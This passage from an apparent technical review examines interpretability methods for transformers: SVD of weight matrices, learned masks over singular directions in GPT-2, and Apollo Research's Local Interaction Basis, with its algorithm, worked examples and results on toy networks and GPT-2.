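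They also tried to settle a disagreement in earlier work on compressing models, where one group had found small singular values essential and another had improved performance by removing them. They fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) to answer yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed within the error bars when they removed the smallest tenth of singular values before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they removed the smallest tenth after fine-tuning. Removing the largest tenth after fine-tuning brought accuracy close to guessing.

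Staats and colleagues conclude that the weak directions become important only through fine-tuning, but their experiment doesn't establish this. In the first case, fine-tuning could have repaired the damage, so the weak directions may already have mattered before fine-tuning. The results from Pythia, which had not been fine-tuned, suggest that they did.

Deleting the parts of a network that look random is also unsafe. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, keeping the first two layers of one frozen at their random starting values. The frozen network reached 46% accuracy and the fully trained one 53.5%. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still reached about 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance accuracy because its later layers had learned to rely on small details of the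 random layers' output. A comparison with the Marchenko-Pastur law can therefore locate learning, but it cannot identify the directions that the rest of the network depends on.

### Selecting directions for a task

Removing a tenth of a matrix is a blunt test, because it affects dozens of directions at once and measures only general damage. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, gave each singular direction of GPT-2 small its own dial and let an optimiser set the dials for one task at a time. They used three tasks:

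- Indirect object identification: after "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna".
- Gender pronouns: after "So David is a really great friend, isn't", it should continue with "he".
- Greater-than: given a war that lasted from 1314 to "13", it should complete the second year with a number above 14.

They took the SVD of each head's query-key and OV matrices and of both MLP matrices, first adding the biases as an extra row or column. Each term s·w·rᵀ then got a mask m between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the term receives its normal input. At m = 0 it receives the input it would have had on a corrupted prompt, which is a similar prompt with a different answer, such as one about Mary instead of David. Intermediate values mix the two. (For query-key matrices the mask simply scales the term, because mixing two prompts there would confuse the attention scores.)

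The optimiser left GPT-2's weights alone and adjusted only the masks, to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ · (sum of all masks).

The first part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the masked model's predictions p_M equal the original predictions p and grows as they differ. The second adds a small penalty for every direction kept. Unlike the 2022 procedure, this method needs one or two thousand training prompts for each task, along with a corrupted version of each prompt.

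| Task | Directions masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal. That is fair for pronouns, but accuracy on indirect objects fell by nine percentage points. The exact-match score on the greater-than task is only 0.33. Many years are correct in that task, so the masked model may often have chosen a different valid year, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure.

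The selections are also larger than the percentages suggest. By my count of ranks, the model would have roughly 37,000 singular directions, so keeping 9% would leave about 3,200.

A masked-out direction also stays active, but it acts on the corrupted prompt instead of the original. If the two prompts have the same grammar and differ in one name, a direction that handles the grammar behaves the same on both, so the optimiser can mask it without changing the model's output. The selected directions are therefore those that distinguish David from Mary, and a model with only those directions could not write a sentence.

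Two results suggest that the selection is more than an accident of the optimiser. For indirect objects, the masks stayed high mainly in heads that earlier researchers had identified as important for the task, such as those that copy the right name. Ahmad and colleagues also report that their selections matched the full model's predictions much better than selections of the largest directions or of random ones. Like the 2022 control, though, these comparisons don't test singular directions against other directions in the same space. One could test this by rotating each head's directions, learning new masks, and checking whether it takes more directions to match the full model's predictions.

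The data also helped with query-key matrices, which Millidge and Black had mostly failed to interpret. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each direction added to the attention between words in actual prompts, instead of translating the directions into tokens. In head 6 of layer 9, one direction gave high scores to names such as "Mary" and low scores to actions such as "went" and "gave". The head's strongest direction mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, whatever it was, and the researchers found similar directions in other heads.

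### A readable direction that the task does not need

In the most telling case, from the pronoun task, the optimiser set the mask to almost zero for a direction that was ideal by the standards of 2022, both strong and readable. It was the first direction of the OV matrix in head 7 of GPT-2 small's last layer. Its singular value is 22.07, and its top tokens are "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She".

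The reason is that the direction is about equally active whether the prompt is about a man or a woman, with average activations of 0.755 for men and 0.774 for women. By contrast, the first direction in head 9 of the previous layer, which has a similar token list and a singular value of only 9.15, had an average activation of −0.273 for men and 0.652 for women, and it kept a full mask. The 31st direction of a head in layer 6, which has a singular value of 4.64 and a list of words like "they", also kept a full mask.

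The direction in the last layer can still matter despite its near-zero mask. A direction with the same activation on every prompt works like a bias. It may shift the scores of feminine words a good deal, but by the same amount for David as for Mary. Its token list correctly describes what it writes but not when it writes, which depends on the inputs.

Ahmad and colleagues also intervened on the directions that did distinguish the two cases. They replaced each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender and multiplied its strength, by 20 in one set of runs. The model then almost always switched pronouns. On prompts about men, the score of "he" went from about 2.5 above that of "she" to about 42 below it. This is good evidence that the directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute without amplification, because a change that large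 is far outside the model's normal range.

### SVD without training on MLPs and newer models

The main attraction of the 2022 method is that it needs no training, and other researchers have kept this advantage. For example, *From Weights to Concepts*, a 2026 paper, applies the SVD to the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. MLPs are harder to analyze this way because a nonlinearity separates their two matrices.

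Xue and Andrzejak study MLPs in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. They call each rank-one term a detector-effector unit, after its input and output directions, and estimate how much each unit contributes directly to the model's predictions. This is a better test than reading the unit's tokens. In experiments on the GPT-2 family, they report finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network, such as sparse autoencoders, while staying faithful to the weights.

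An SVD is fast because it needs no training, and it is faithful to the weights because its terms always add up to the original matrix. Both would also be true of an SVD of a random matrix, so neither advantage shows whether the units are the right ones.

Miyashita's *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* covers more recent models (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B), but only their unembedding matrices, not their heads or MLPs. Miyashita took the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 singular directions and scored each list by the average cosine similarity between the tokens' rows in the unembedding. The mean score was 0.14 for GPT-OSS, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma.

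These scores don't track readability very well. Gemma's highest-scoring list, at 0.88, consists of English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long s. Several of Qwen's highest-scoring lists are Korean characters that share a script but no meaning. A clear list of software terms in GPT-OSS, including "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors", scored only 0.19. There is also no comparison with random directions, which matters because the top tokens for any direction are those whose rows point furthest along it, so they share a component and tend to resemble each other even if the direction means nothing.

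Miyashita's comparison of models before and after instruction tuning is more useful, because it bears on whether singular directions are stable. Gemma's lists did not change. In Qwen, several lists of punctuation became lists of words in various languages. Miyashita attributes this change to tuning reassigning those directions. Another possible explanation is that Qwen's singular values are so close together that a small change in the weights could mix or reorder their directions. They fall only from 22.9 to 14.3 between the second and the twentieth, or less than 3% per step on average.

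In their study of Gemma-2-2B, Manvi and Tajreen measured how much of the vector that a layer writes lies along each direction, averaged over real text. They compared singular directions of the whole weight matrix, singular directions of separate blocks of its columns, and random directions. Block directions captured much more than whole-matrix directions, and random directions captured almost nothing. In the MLP of layer 12, a block direction captured 12.2% of the squared length on average, compared with 1.5% for a whole-matrix direction.

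This comparison understates how well the whole-matrix SVD does. Its directions are at right angles, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%, and with the default 36 directions for an MLP, the average can't exceed 2.8%. Directions from different blocks can overlap, and 36 of them can average 12.2% only if much of the same output is counted many times. The whole-matrix SVD's average of 1.5% means that its 36 strongest directions, out of 2,304, together account for about half of what the MLP writes.

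### What stands of the 2022 claim

Millidge and Black were right that the SVD of a trained matrix finds learned structure. The strongest directions match directions in the data, account for much of a layer's output, and do the most damage when removed, and their singular values depart from the Marchenko-Pastur law. Some directions with clear token lists also control the words on those lists, as the pronoun experiments show.

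However, strength is a poor guide to how much an individual direction matters. The weakest tenth of an MLP matrix's directions can matter more than those in the middle, and a task may depend on the 31st direction of one head but not on the first direction of another. A token list is similarly limited, because it shows what a direction writes but not whether the direction responds to anything relevant. The methods that corrected these two errors ran the model on text, whereas part of the 2022 method's appeal was that it didn't need to.

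None of them shows that a network's features should lie along singular vectors. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) point out that several studies had assumed this alignment for attention heads without sound justification, and they set out to explain why and when it holds.

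## How the local interaction basis is built

The SVD of a weight matrix uses no information about the matrix's inputs or about whether later layers use its output. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, May 2024), from the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a method that uses both. The method describes each layer's activations in new coordinates, chosen so that directions with no effect disappear and each remaining direction affects as few directions as possible in the next layer. The researchers expected the new directions to correspond to features.

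### Redundant parameters

The method starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. For example, an attention head's output depends on its value and output matrices only through their product. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the theoretical companion to the method, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argue that trained networks probably contain more redundancy than this, and that it hides the structure researchers are looking for. They expect more redundancy because singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models with redundant parameters, predicts that training favours solutions with more of it and that these generalise better to new data.

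The theory measures redundancy by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space around a solution where the loss is within ε of that solution's loss. The learning coefficient is

λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε · d log V(ε) / dε.

If V(ε) is proportional to a power of ε, λ is the exponent. Suppose a network has three parameters and its loss is w₁². To keep the loss below ε, w₁ has to stay within √ε of zero, but w₂ and w₃ can take any value. The volume is therefore proportional to ε^½, and λ is ½. Doubling λ gives 1, the number of parameters that affect the loss.

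Bushnaq and colleagues change the definition of λ in two ways and call the resulting 2λ the effective parameter count. They measure loss by how far the outputs move from the trained network's own outputs, because two different functions can have the same training loss. They also use a small positive ε instead of taking the limit as ε goes to zero, so that functions that differ only by noise count as the same. They have no general rule for choosing ε. They conjecture that a description with all redundancy removed would need only as many parameters as the effective count.

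Their paper identifies three sources of redundancy, which they don't claim is a complete list:

- Linear dependence among activations. If two activations in a layer are equal on every input, we can add any amount to the weight on one and subtract it from the weight on the other without changing anything. Each dependence of this kind frees one parameter for every neuron in the next layer.
- Linear dependence among gradients. If small changes along some direction in a layer never affect the network's output, the weights that write to that direction can change slightly at no cost.
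- Synchronised neurons. A ReLU, the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, is either on or off for a given input. Neurons that are always on for the same inputs behave together like a linear layer with a switch, so changes to the weights before them can cancel changes to the weights after them.

Removing redundancy removes connections, which should make the computation easier to see. When two activations are equal, for example, we can move all the weight onto one and disconnect the other. Bushnaq and colleagues prove a more general result for simple ReLU networks. For every parameter freed by dependent activations or synchronised neurons, some description of the network has at least one pair of directions in adjacent layers that don't interact.

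However, the proof uses a construction that they consider impractical for real networks. The basis they propose instead removes dependence among activations and among gradients, but does not address synchronised neurons. The proof therefore covers only one of the two redundancies that the practical method removes, and the claim that this method yields sparser interactions in nonlinear networks is a conjecture.

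The practical method uses a shortcut to find redundant parameters. For a weight that connects activation j to neuron i, the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weight is activation j times the derivative with respect to neuron i's input. The curvature of the loss around the solution therefore depends on products of activations and gradients. If activations and gradients are statistically independent, and different layers can be treated separately, the curvature splits into two matrices for each layer, one computed from activations and one from gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues call these strong assumptions, although other researchers had used them with some success.

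### The algorithm

The method first requires the network to be a chain, in which each layer is a function of the one before. For a transformer, this means treating the residual stream as part of every layer's input and output. The researchers also replace each bias with a weight on an extra activation that always equals 1. The steps are then:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record each layer's activations. Subtract their mean and rotate them onto their PCA directions.
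2. Drop the directions with almost no variance and divide each of the others by its standard deviation. This is called whitening, and afterwards the activations vary equally in every direction.
3. In the last layer, apply only the first step. Its centred PCA coordinates are its final coordinates.
4. Move back one layer. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's final coordinates with respect to this layer's whitened coordinates.
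5. Stack the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors, which are its input directions. Rotate the whitened activations onto them.
6. Drop the directions with singular values of almost zero, because they have no effect on the next layer's coordinates. Multiply each of the others by its singular value.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the first layer.

With n inputs and d′ coordinates in the next layer, the tall matrix has n·d′ rows, which makes it impractical to store. One can instead average JᵀJ over the inputs, where J is the Jacobian for one input, to get a small square matrix M. The eigenvectors of M are the right singular vectors of the tall matrix, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values divided by n.

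For every layer but the last, the whole transformation is a single matrix that multiplies the layer's activations:

C = √Λ · V · (√D)⁺ · U · H

The factors act from right to left:

- H subtracts the mean of each activation. A matrix can do this because one activation always equals 1.
- U rotates the centred activations onto their PCA directions.
- (√D)⁺ divides each direction by its standard deviation. D holds the variances, and the plus sign means that directions with zero variance become zero instead of causing a division by zero.
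- V rotates the whitened activations onto the eigenvectors of M.
- √Λ multiplies each direction by its singular value, where Λ holds the eigenvalues of M.

The method whitens the activations before the second rotation because whitened activations stay whitened when rotated. The second rotation can therefore align the directions with the Jacobians without making the coordinates correlated again.

### A worked example

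Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, a₁ and a₂, with mean zero and variances of 100 and 1. The next layer is the last and computes a single number, y = 2a₂. PCA ranks a₁ first, with 99% of the variance, although the next layer doesn't use it.

When the local interaction basis (LIB) is built for this example, H and U change nothing, and whitening gives a₁/10 and a₂. On every input, the Jacobian of y with respect to these is (0, 2), so M has rows (0, 0) and (0, 4). The singular value is 0 for the first direction and 2 for the second, so LIB discards a₁ and keeps one coordinate, 2a₂.

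Now suppose that the next layer computes y = 0.3a₁ + 4a₂. In whitened coordinates this is 3·(a₁/10) + 4·a₂, so the Jacobian is (3, 4). Its singular values are 5 along (0.6, 0.8) and 0 in the perpendicular direction. LIB again keeps one coordinate, 5·(0.6·a₁/10 + 0.8·a₂), which equals 0.3a₁ + 4a₂. Because a₁ varies ten times as much as a₂, their contributions to the variation in y are in the ratio 3 to 4, even though the weight on a₂ is about 13 times the weight on a₁.

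In both cases the remaining coordinate equals y. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that in any network without nonlinearities, each LIB coordinate affects exactly one coordinate in the next layer. For such a network, LIB amounts to an SVD of each weight matrix after adjusting it for the variation in its inputs. This adjustment answers Sharkey's objection to singular vectors. For example, if the inputs to the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) vary ten times as much along (1, -1) as along (1, 1), the adjusted strengths are 3 along (1, 1) and 10 along (1, -1). LIB therefore puts (1, -1) first, as PCA on the outputs does.

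In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes from one input to the next. The singular vectors of a single Jacobian give the sparsest interactions for that input, but there is no such guarantee for a whole dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their choice of directions as a guess.

### Why the method works backwards

In a transformer, the residual stream passes every direction on to the next layer, whether or not anything uses it later. The method can still discard unused directions because the next layer's coordinates are already scaled by their effect on the layer after that. If it looked at each pair of layers in isolation, it could never discard a direction of the stream. When a direction is only copied forward and nothing later uses the copy, the copy has a scale of zero, and so does the original.

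The original proposal was a global basis, which uses the derivatives of the last layer instead of the next one. The global basis is closer to the theory, but Bushnaq and colleagues preferred the local version because it gave similar results with less computation.

Either version probably removes few directions entirely. By default, the code treats a principal component as zero only if it is below 10⁻¹⁵, and according to the theory paper, real activations never have exactly zero variance in any direction. Most of the sorting therefore comes from the final scaling, which ranks weak directions last.

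The basis also has an advantage over the SVD of the weights. Doubling one activation and halving every weight that multiplies it leaves the network's function unchanged, but can change the singular vectors of its weight matrices. The LIB coordinates stay the same, up to sign, under this or any other invertible linear change of a layer's activations, unless M has repeated eigenvalues. Repeated eigenvalues leave the directions undetermined, as repeated singular values do in an SVD.

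### Estimating Jacobians with random signs

Computing the Jacobians for a transformer takes a lot of computation. An activation at one position can affect the next layer at every later position, so the calculation has to cover all pairs of positions. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce the computation with stochastic sources, a technique used in particle physics. For each sequence, they draw a random sign, +1 or −1, for every position. They multiply a coordinate's value at each position by that position's sign, add up the results, and differentiate the total once, instead of differentiating the value at each position separately.

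This works because M depends on sums of products over positions. For example, if a coordinate's derivatives at two positions are 3 and 4, the exact sum of squares is 25. The estimate is (3 + 4)² = 49 when the two random signs are equal and (3 − 4)² = 1 when they differ. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 25. A single estimate can be far off, but the errors tend to cancel over many sequences.

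The researchers used only one draw per sequence, because computing time is better used on more sequences than on more draws. For the basis calculation in MLP layers, one draw gives the exact result, since each position affects only itself. Using random signs for the next layer's coordinates as well gave large errors, so the researchers summed over those coordinates in full.

Even with this saving, the calculation for GPT-2 small took about 24 hours of GPU time. It used 51 million tokens for the PCA, but only 512,000 for the Jacobians.

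### The interaction graph

The new coordinates become the nodes of a graph, with edges between coordinates in adjacent layers. To measure the strength of an edge, Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced as a way to attribute a network's output to its inputs. The method adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Between layers the baseline is zero, and the attribution of coordinate i in the next layer to coordinate j in this one is

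A_ij(x) = f_j · ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂z_j at z = αf) dα.

Here f is this layer's vector of coordinates on input x, and F is the function that maps it to the next layer.

If F multiplies two coordinates with values 2 and 3, the output is 6. Multiplying each coordinate by its gradient at the actual input gives 2×3 = 6 and 3×2 = 6, which counts the output twice. Along the line from zero to the input, the gradients grow steadily from zero to 3 and 2, so their averages are 1.5 and 1. Using these averages gives each coordinate an attribution of 3, and the two add up to the output of 6, a property called completeness. For a ReLU layer, once the biases are folded in, the gradient is constant along the line, so it only needs to be evaluated once. The researchers used the same shortcut as an approximation for GPT-2's smoother nonlinearity.

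Bushnaq and colleagues chose integrated gradients because they considered it the only method with a set of desirable properties, including completeness and consistent behaviour under changes of coordinates. However, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) found flaws in earlier uniqueness claims and added another axiom to repair them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness results fix the class of attribution methods and the path in advance. Integrated gradients is therefore a reasonable choice, but not a mathematically necessary one.

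The strength of an edge is the root mean square of its attributions over the dataset. A plain average would let positive and negative attributions cancel, so an important edge could appear to have no strength. However, the root-mean-square strengths no longer satisfy completeness.

Edge ablation tests how sparse the interactions are by finding how few edges the network needs to stay close to a chosen accuracy or loss. To remove the edge from coordinate j to coordinate i, the researchers run the layer with j set to zero and keep only the value of i. They take all the other values from a normal run and pass the combined values through the rest of the network. They sort the edges by strength and search for the largest number they can remove, weakest first, while staying close to that level.

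The count depends on edge strength being a good guide to importance. If a weak edge matters a lot, the search has to stop early, and the network looks denser than it is. Setting coordinates to zero can also produce activations that never occur in normal use.

Bushnaq and colleagues look for modules with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing a graph into groups. It searches for groups whose internal edges carry more weight than expected from the total weight at each node. They set each edge's weight to the logarithm of the ratio between its strength and the strength of the weakest edge needed to keep the network accurate. Two edges at ten times this threshold strength therefore count as much as one at a hundred times the threshold.

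The logarithm comes from the theory paper's rough calculation of how connections between modules reduce redundancy. If two modules don't interact, changing redundant parameters in one can't affect which parameters are redundant in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect modular networks to have more redundancy overall, and expect training to favour them. They admit this could fail if most good solutions are not modular.

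### What the method assumes

LIB is only loosely weight-based. The weights enter the calculation through the Jacobian, which for a ReLU layer is the weight matrix with the rows for inactive neurons set to zero. But the data determine which neurons are active, as well as the means and variances, so a different dataset gives a different basis for the same network.

The method also assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. C can't produce more coordinates than the layer has activations, so it can't give every feature in superposition its own coordinate. Apollo Research made this assumption partly to start with the simplest version of the theory and partly to try something different from other research at the time. The coordinates are also uncorrelated over the dataset, so if a network had one feature for France and another for Paris, which tend to appear together, LIB could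 not return both unchanged.

The method also assumes that one fixed basis suits every input. Because M is an average, it favours directions that affect the next layer on many inputs. Suppose that, in whitened coordinates, the next layer has a derivative of 10 along one direction on one input in a thousand, and zero otherwise. This adds 0.1 to M. A direction with a derivative of 0.5 on every input adds 0.25, so it ranks higher, even though the first direction matters far more on the rare inputs where its derivative is not zero. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first form of parameter decomposition, drops this assumption and looks for directions in the parameters that are redundant on some inputs but not on others.

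## The local interaction basis on small networks and on GPT-2

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with PCA on a small transformer that adds numbers, a small image classifier, and two language models. LIB starts from the PCA directions and then rotates them to suit the next layer, so the comparison shows whether the extra rotation helps. It helped in the image classifier and gave mixed results for addition. In the language models, the new directions were no easier to understand than the PCA ones.

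### Modular addition

The first network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. It is a one-block transformer with four attention heads, an MLP of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The researchers used 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums to train the network and compute both bases, and kept the rest for testing. They trained five copies from different random seeds, and all five got every test sum right.

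Researchers had worked out how transformers do addition modulo 113, which makes it a good first test. In the simplest version, the network's score for each possible answer a is cos(2π(x + y − a)/113), which is highest when a is correct. The correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so this wave alone barely separates them. Trained networks therefore combine several waves of different frequencies. For example, a wave with 49 times the frequency gives the same neighbours a score of −0.91. A good basis should show which directions carry which frequencies, and a Fourier transform measures this by splitting each direction's variance by frequency.

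Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for directions that vary a lot but have no effect later in the network. They inspected the first 25 directions between the attention layer and the MLP in each copy, and counted those with visible incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They found about 14 among the 125 PCA directions and 3 among the 125 LIB directions. (Their list of the PCA directions contains 15, six of them from one copy.) PCA had many more irrelevant directions just before the unembedding, but they consider that failure fairly trivial because one could run PCA after the unembedding instead.

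The low count for LIB partly follows from how the method is defined. LIB multiplies each coordinate by its effect on the next layer, so a coordinate with no effect shrinks, and its incoming edges shrink with it. The count mainly shows that the algorithm removes what it was designed to remove. We can't tell from it whether the remaining directions are the ones the network uses.

The frequencies are more informative for that. The researchers counted how many of the top ten directions in each of three layers had more than 90% of their variance in a single Fourier term.

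| Random seed | PCA directions | LIB directions | LIB's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 14 | −2 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | none |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | none |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | none |
| 4 | 5 | 13 | +8 |

LIB leads PCA by 74 to 68 overall, but only because PCA did badly on seed 4. Without that seed, PCA leads by 63 to 61. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB's directions are not clearly closer to single frequencies than PCA's. Yet at the end of their paper they describe LIB's representations of the toy models as more interpretable, which seems inconsistent with that conclusion.

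They then removed edges, weakest first, while the network stayed above 99.9% accuracy. Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA for all five seeds. Across the MLP, it needed fewer for three seeds and more for the other two. If the two bases were equally good, LIB would need fewer edges for all five seeds about one time in 32, so the attention result is suggestive, but the MLP result is consistent with chance. For seed 0, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and the global basis needed 131. Both needed 82 across the MLP.

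The main part of the paper shows the interaction graph that the researchers say they picked as the simplest of the five. It looks much better than these results, with clean modules, most of which handle one of the network's main frequencies (49, 38 and 36). The researchers also lowered the Leiden algorithm's resolution setting, which controls how finely it divides a graph, from the default of 1 to 0.5. The modules were less clear for the other seeds, and they concluded that their procedure did not find modules reliably.

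### Animals and vehicles

The image classifiers learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Six classes are animals and four are vehicles, although the paper counts five of each. Each classifier has two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues again trained five copies, which classified between 46.6% and 48.4% of the test images correctly. This is not much better than the 41% that logistic regression achieves on the pixels, and far below the 87% of an early convolutional network. They expected such a simple network to rely on cues like hue and brightness rather than shapes.

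Here LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers and for every seed. In the LIB graph, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. This is very sparse, since the two hidden layers have 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible edges between them. It would have been useful to know how many edges a graph of the individual neurons needed, but the paper compares LIB only with PCA.

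A path of strong edges runs through the whole LIB graph, with one direction in each layer, and these directions separate animals from vehicles. The researchers measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen animal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen vehicle. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The single LIB direction in the final layer reaches 0.932, compared with 0.946 from adding up the network's output probabilities for each group.

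PCA spreads the same distinction between animals and vehicles over several directions. The two methods use the same directions in the output layer, because LIB starts there with plain PCA, so LIB's advantage must come from the earlier layers. PCA on the pixels ignores what the network does with them, so it may not find a direction that separates animals from vehicles. LIB works backwards from the outputs, where this distinction is important, and can trace it to the pixels.

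However, whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle explains only 54% of the variance along the direction. The rest could be noise, or the direction could have a second function. To find out, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for that image's true group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which they took as support for their interpretation.

The replacement gives the network part of the answer, though, and this accounts for the whole improvement. Before the replacement, the network puts 88.2% of images in the right group and 47.6% in the right class. When it gets the class right, it nearly always gets the group right too, so it correctly classifies about 47.6/88.2 = 54% of the images it puts in the right group. If we correct the group for the other images and the network does equally well on them, its overall accuracy should be about 54%.

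The experiment is still good evidence that later layers use this direction to tell animals from vehicles, since otherwise the label would not have helped. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the variance is noise, because if the direction also had a second function, overwriting it might have done damage that the extra information from the label made up for. A fairer test would set the direction according to the network's own choice of group, right or wrong. If accuracy then stayed at 47.6%, the remaining variance would be dispensable.

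### GPT-2 and TinyStories

The two language models were GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and TinyStories-1M, which was trained on simple children's stories and has 8 layers and a 64-dimensional stream. Bushnaq and colleagues concentrate on GPT-2. They show its sixth block in detail and note that the other blocks look similar.

The first four LIB directions are interpretable, and all track a token's position in the text. The first direction marks the first token, and the second increases steadily with position. The third and fourth rise and fall like sine waves, which explains a helix that others had noticed in GPT-2. Position accounts for about 97% of the variance in these four directions. PCA found nearly the same directions, so the second rotation isn't needed to find them.

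The other directions were much harder to interpret. For a random selection, the researchers collected passages of text where the activation was highest, lowest, or in one of four ranges in between. Direction 105 was one of the clearer ones. Its highest activations were often on the first token of a surname or brand name, such as "Nugent" or "Tupperware", but many other examples did not fit. Direction 109 responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, while its activations at the other extreme were mostly on the token "cos". Neither pattern explained the passages in between. Of three more directions chosen at random, two had no clear meaning. The third had strongly negative activations on words about watching, but this didn't explain its other activations.

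The intermediate examples are useful because the extremes alone would have made direction 109 look like a feature for "Hawk". The PCA directions were about as hard to interpret as LIB's. The researchers did not include sparse autoencoders in the comparison, but their subjective view was that autoencoder features were easier to understand than LIB's.

The interaction graph was not much help either. Layer normalisation divides every coordinate by a number computed from all of them, so every input affects every output. To simplify this, the researchers gave that number its own node, which left most of the other connections through layer normalisation one-to-one. The direction for the first token had the strongest effect on this node, as expected, because GPT-2 gives the first token an unusually long vector. The two strongest positional directions also affected most of the outputs of the attention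 layer. Apart from these effects of position, the researchers could make little sense of the graph, which was dense across both the attention layers and the MLPs.

With either LIB or PCA, 80 to 95% of the edges across a layer could be removed before GPT-2's loss rose by 0.1. LIB usually needed slightly fewer edges than PCA in the MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the differences were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, LIB needed fewer in every attention and MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues were blunter when they announced the results than in the paper, describing the gain in sparsity over PCA as slight for TinyStories and absent for GPT-2.

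Two layers with 768 coordinates each have about 590,000 possible edges, so removing 95% of them would still leave nearly 30,000, too many for anyone to follow by hand. A loss increase of 0.1 is also considerable, equivalent to lowering the probability of every correct next token by about a tenth. The researchers acknowledge that the increase is large and that they chose the threshold arbitrarily, to compare the two bases.

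They found no evidence of modules in either language model. They concluded that LIB is promising on toy models but, in its current form, not applicable to large language models.

### Why the method failed on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to what LIB assumes. This is called a "best guess" in a reply, apparently by one of them, in the comments on the announcement. The speculation fits the pattern of results. The addition network needs only a few frequencies and has 128 dimensions to store them in, and the image classifier sorts pictures into only ten classes. GPT-2 has to handle a very wide range of subjects with 768 dimensions.

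But the toy networks also differ from GPT-2 in depth, size and training data, so the pattern doesn't show that superposition is the cause. A more direct test would be to train a small network known to store more features than it has dimensions and check whether LIB fails on it in the same way. The researchers don't report such an experiment.

One reader saw a tension between this explanation and the theory behind LIB. That theory, which Bushnaq and colleagues develop in the companion paper, predicts that trained networks use fewer parameters than they have, while superposition would mean that they represent more features than their layers have dimensions. The reader thought both could be true, since the first is about weights and the second about activations, but only if the network had a rather special and perhaps fragile relationship to its data.

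Arora, Wu and colleagues later reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders. A layer's neurons form an ordinary basis, with as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so a sparse description of a language model doesn't always need an overcomplete dictionary. This complicates the superposition explanation but doesn't refute it, because LIB was applied to the residual stream and not to the MLP neurons. The GPT-2 graphs treat each MLP as a single step from input to output, without nodes for its neurons. The residual stream usually has only a quarter as many dimensions as an MLP has neurons, so it has less room for features.

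Another possible cause is a lack of data. For GPT-2, the researchers computed the Jacobians on only 500 sequences. If a feature appears in one sequence in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 contains it. For TinyStories-1M, whose residual stream is one-twelfth as wide, they used 50,000 sequences. LIB's advantage over PCA was larger there, and the researchers say that either the smaller model or the larger dataset could be the reason.

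More data might therefore have made GPT-2's graph somewhat sparser. It probably would not have made the directions readable, because the researchers reported no interpretable features or modules for TinyStories either. They decided against a larger run on GPT-2 because they would not have considered the result good enough even if the share of removable edges had risen from about 80% to 90%. With little extra compute, they could have computed the basis separately on two halves of the data and checked whether the directions matched. If they didn't match, the poor readability of individual directions would be only weak evidence against the method itself.

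More data would also not fix the problem that LIB uses a single basis for all inputs. LIB ranks directions by their average effect, so a rare feature, such as one that matters only in passages about law, gets little weight however precisely one measures that average. This is less of a problem for the toy networks, because every sum calls for the same algorithm and every photograph shows either an animal or a vehicle. In GPT-2, the readable directions were the ones for position, which is relevant to every token of every text.

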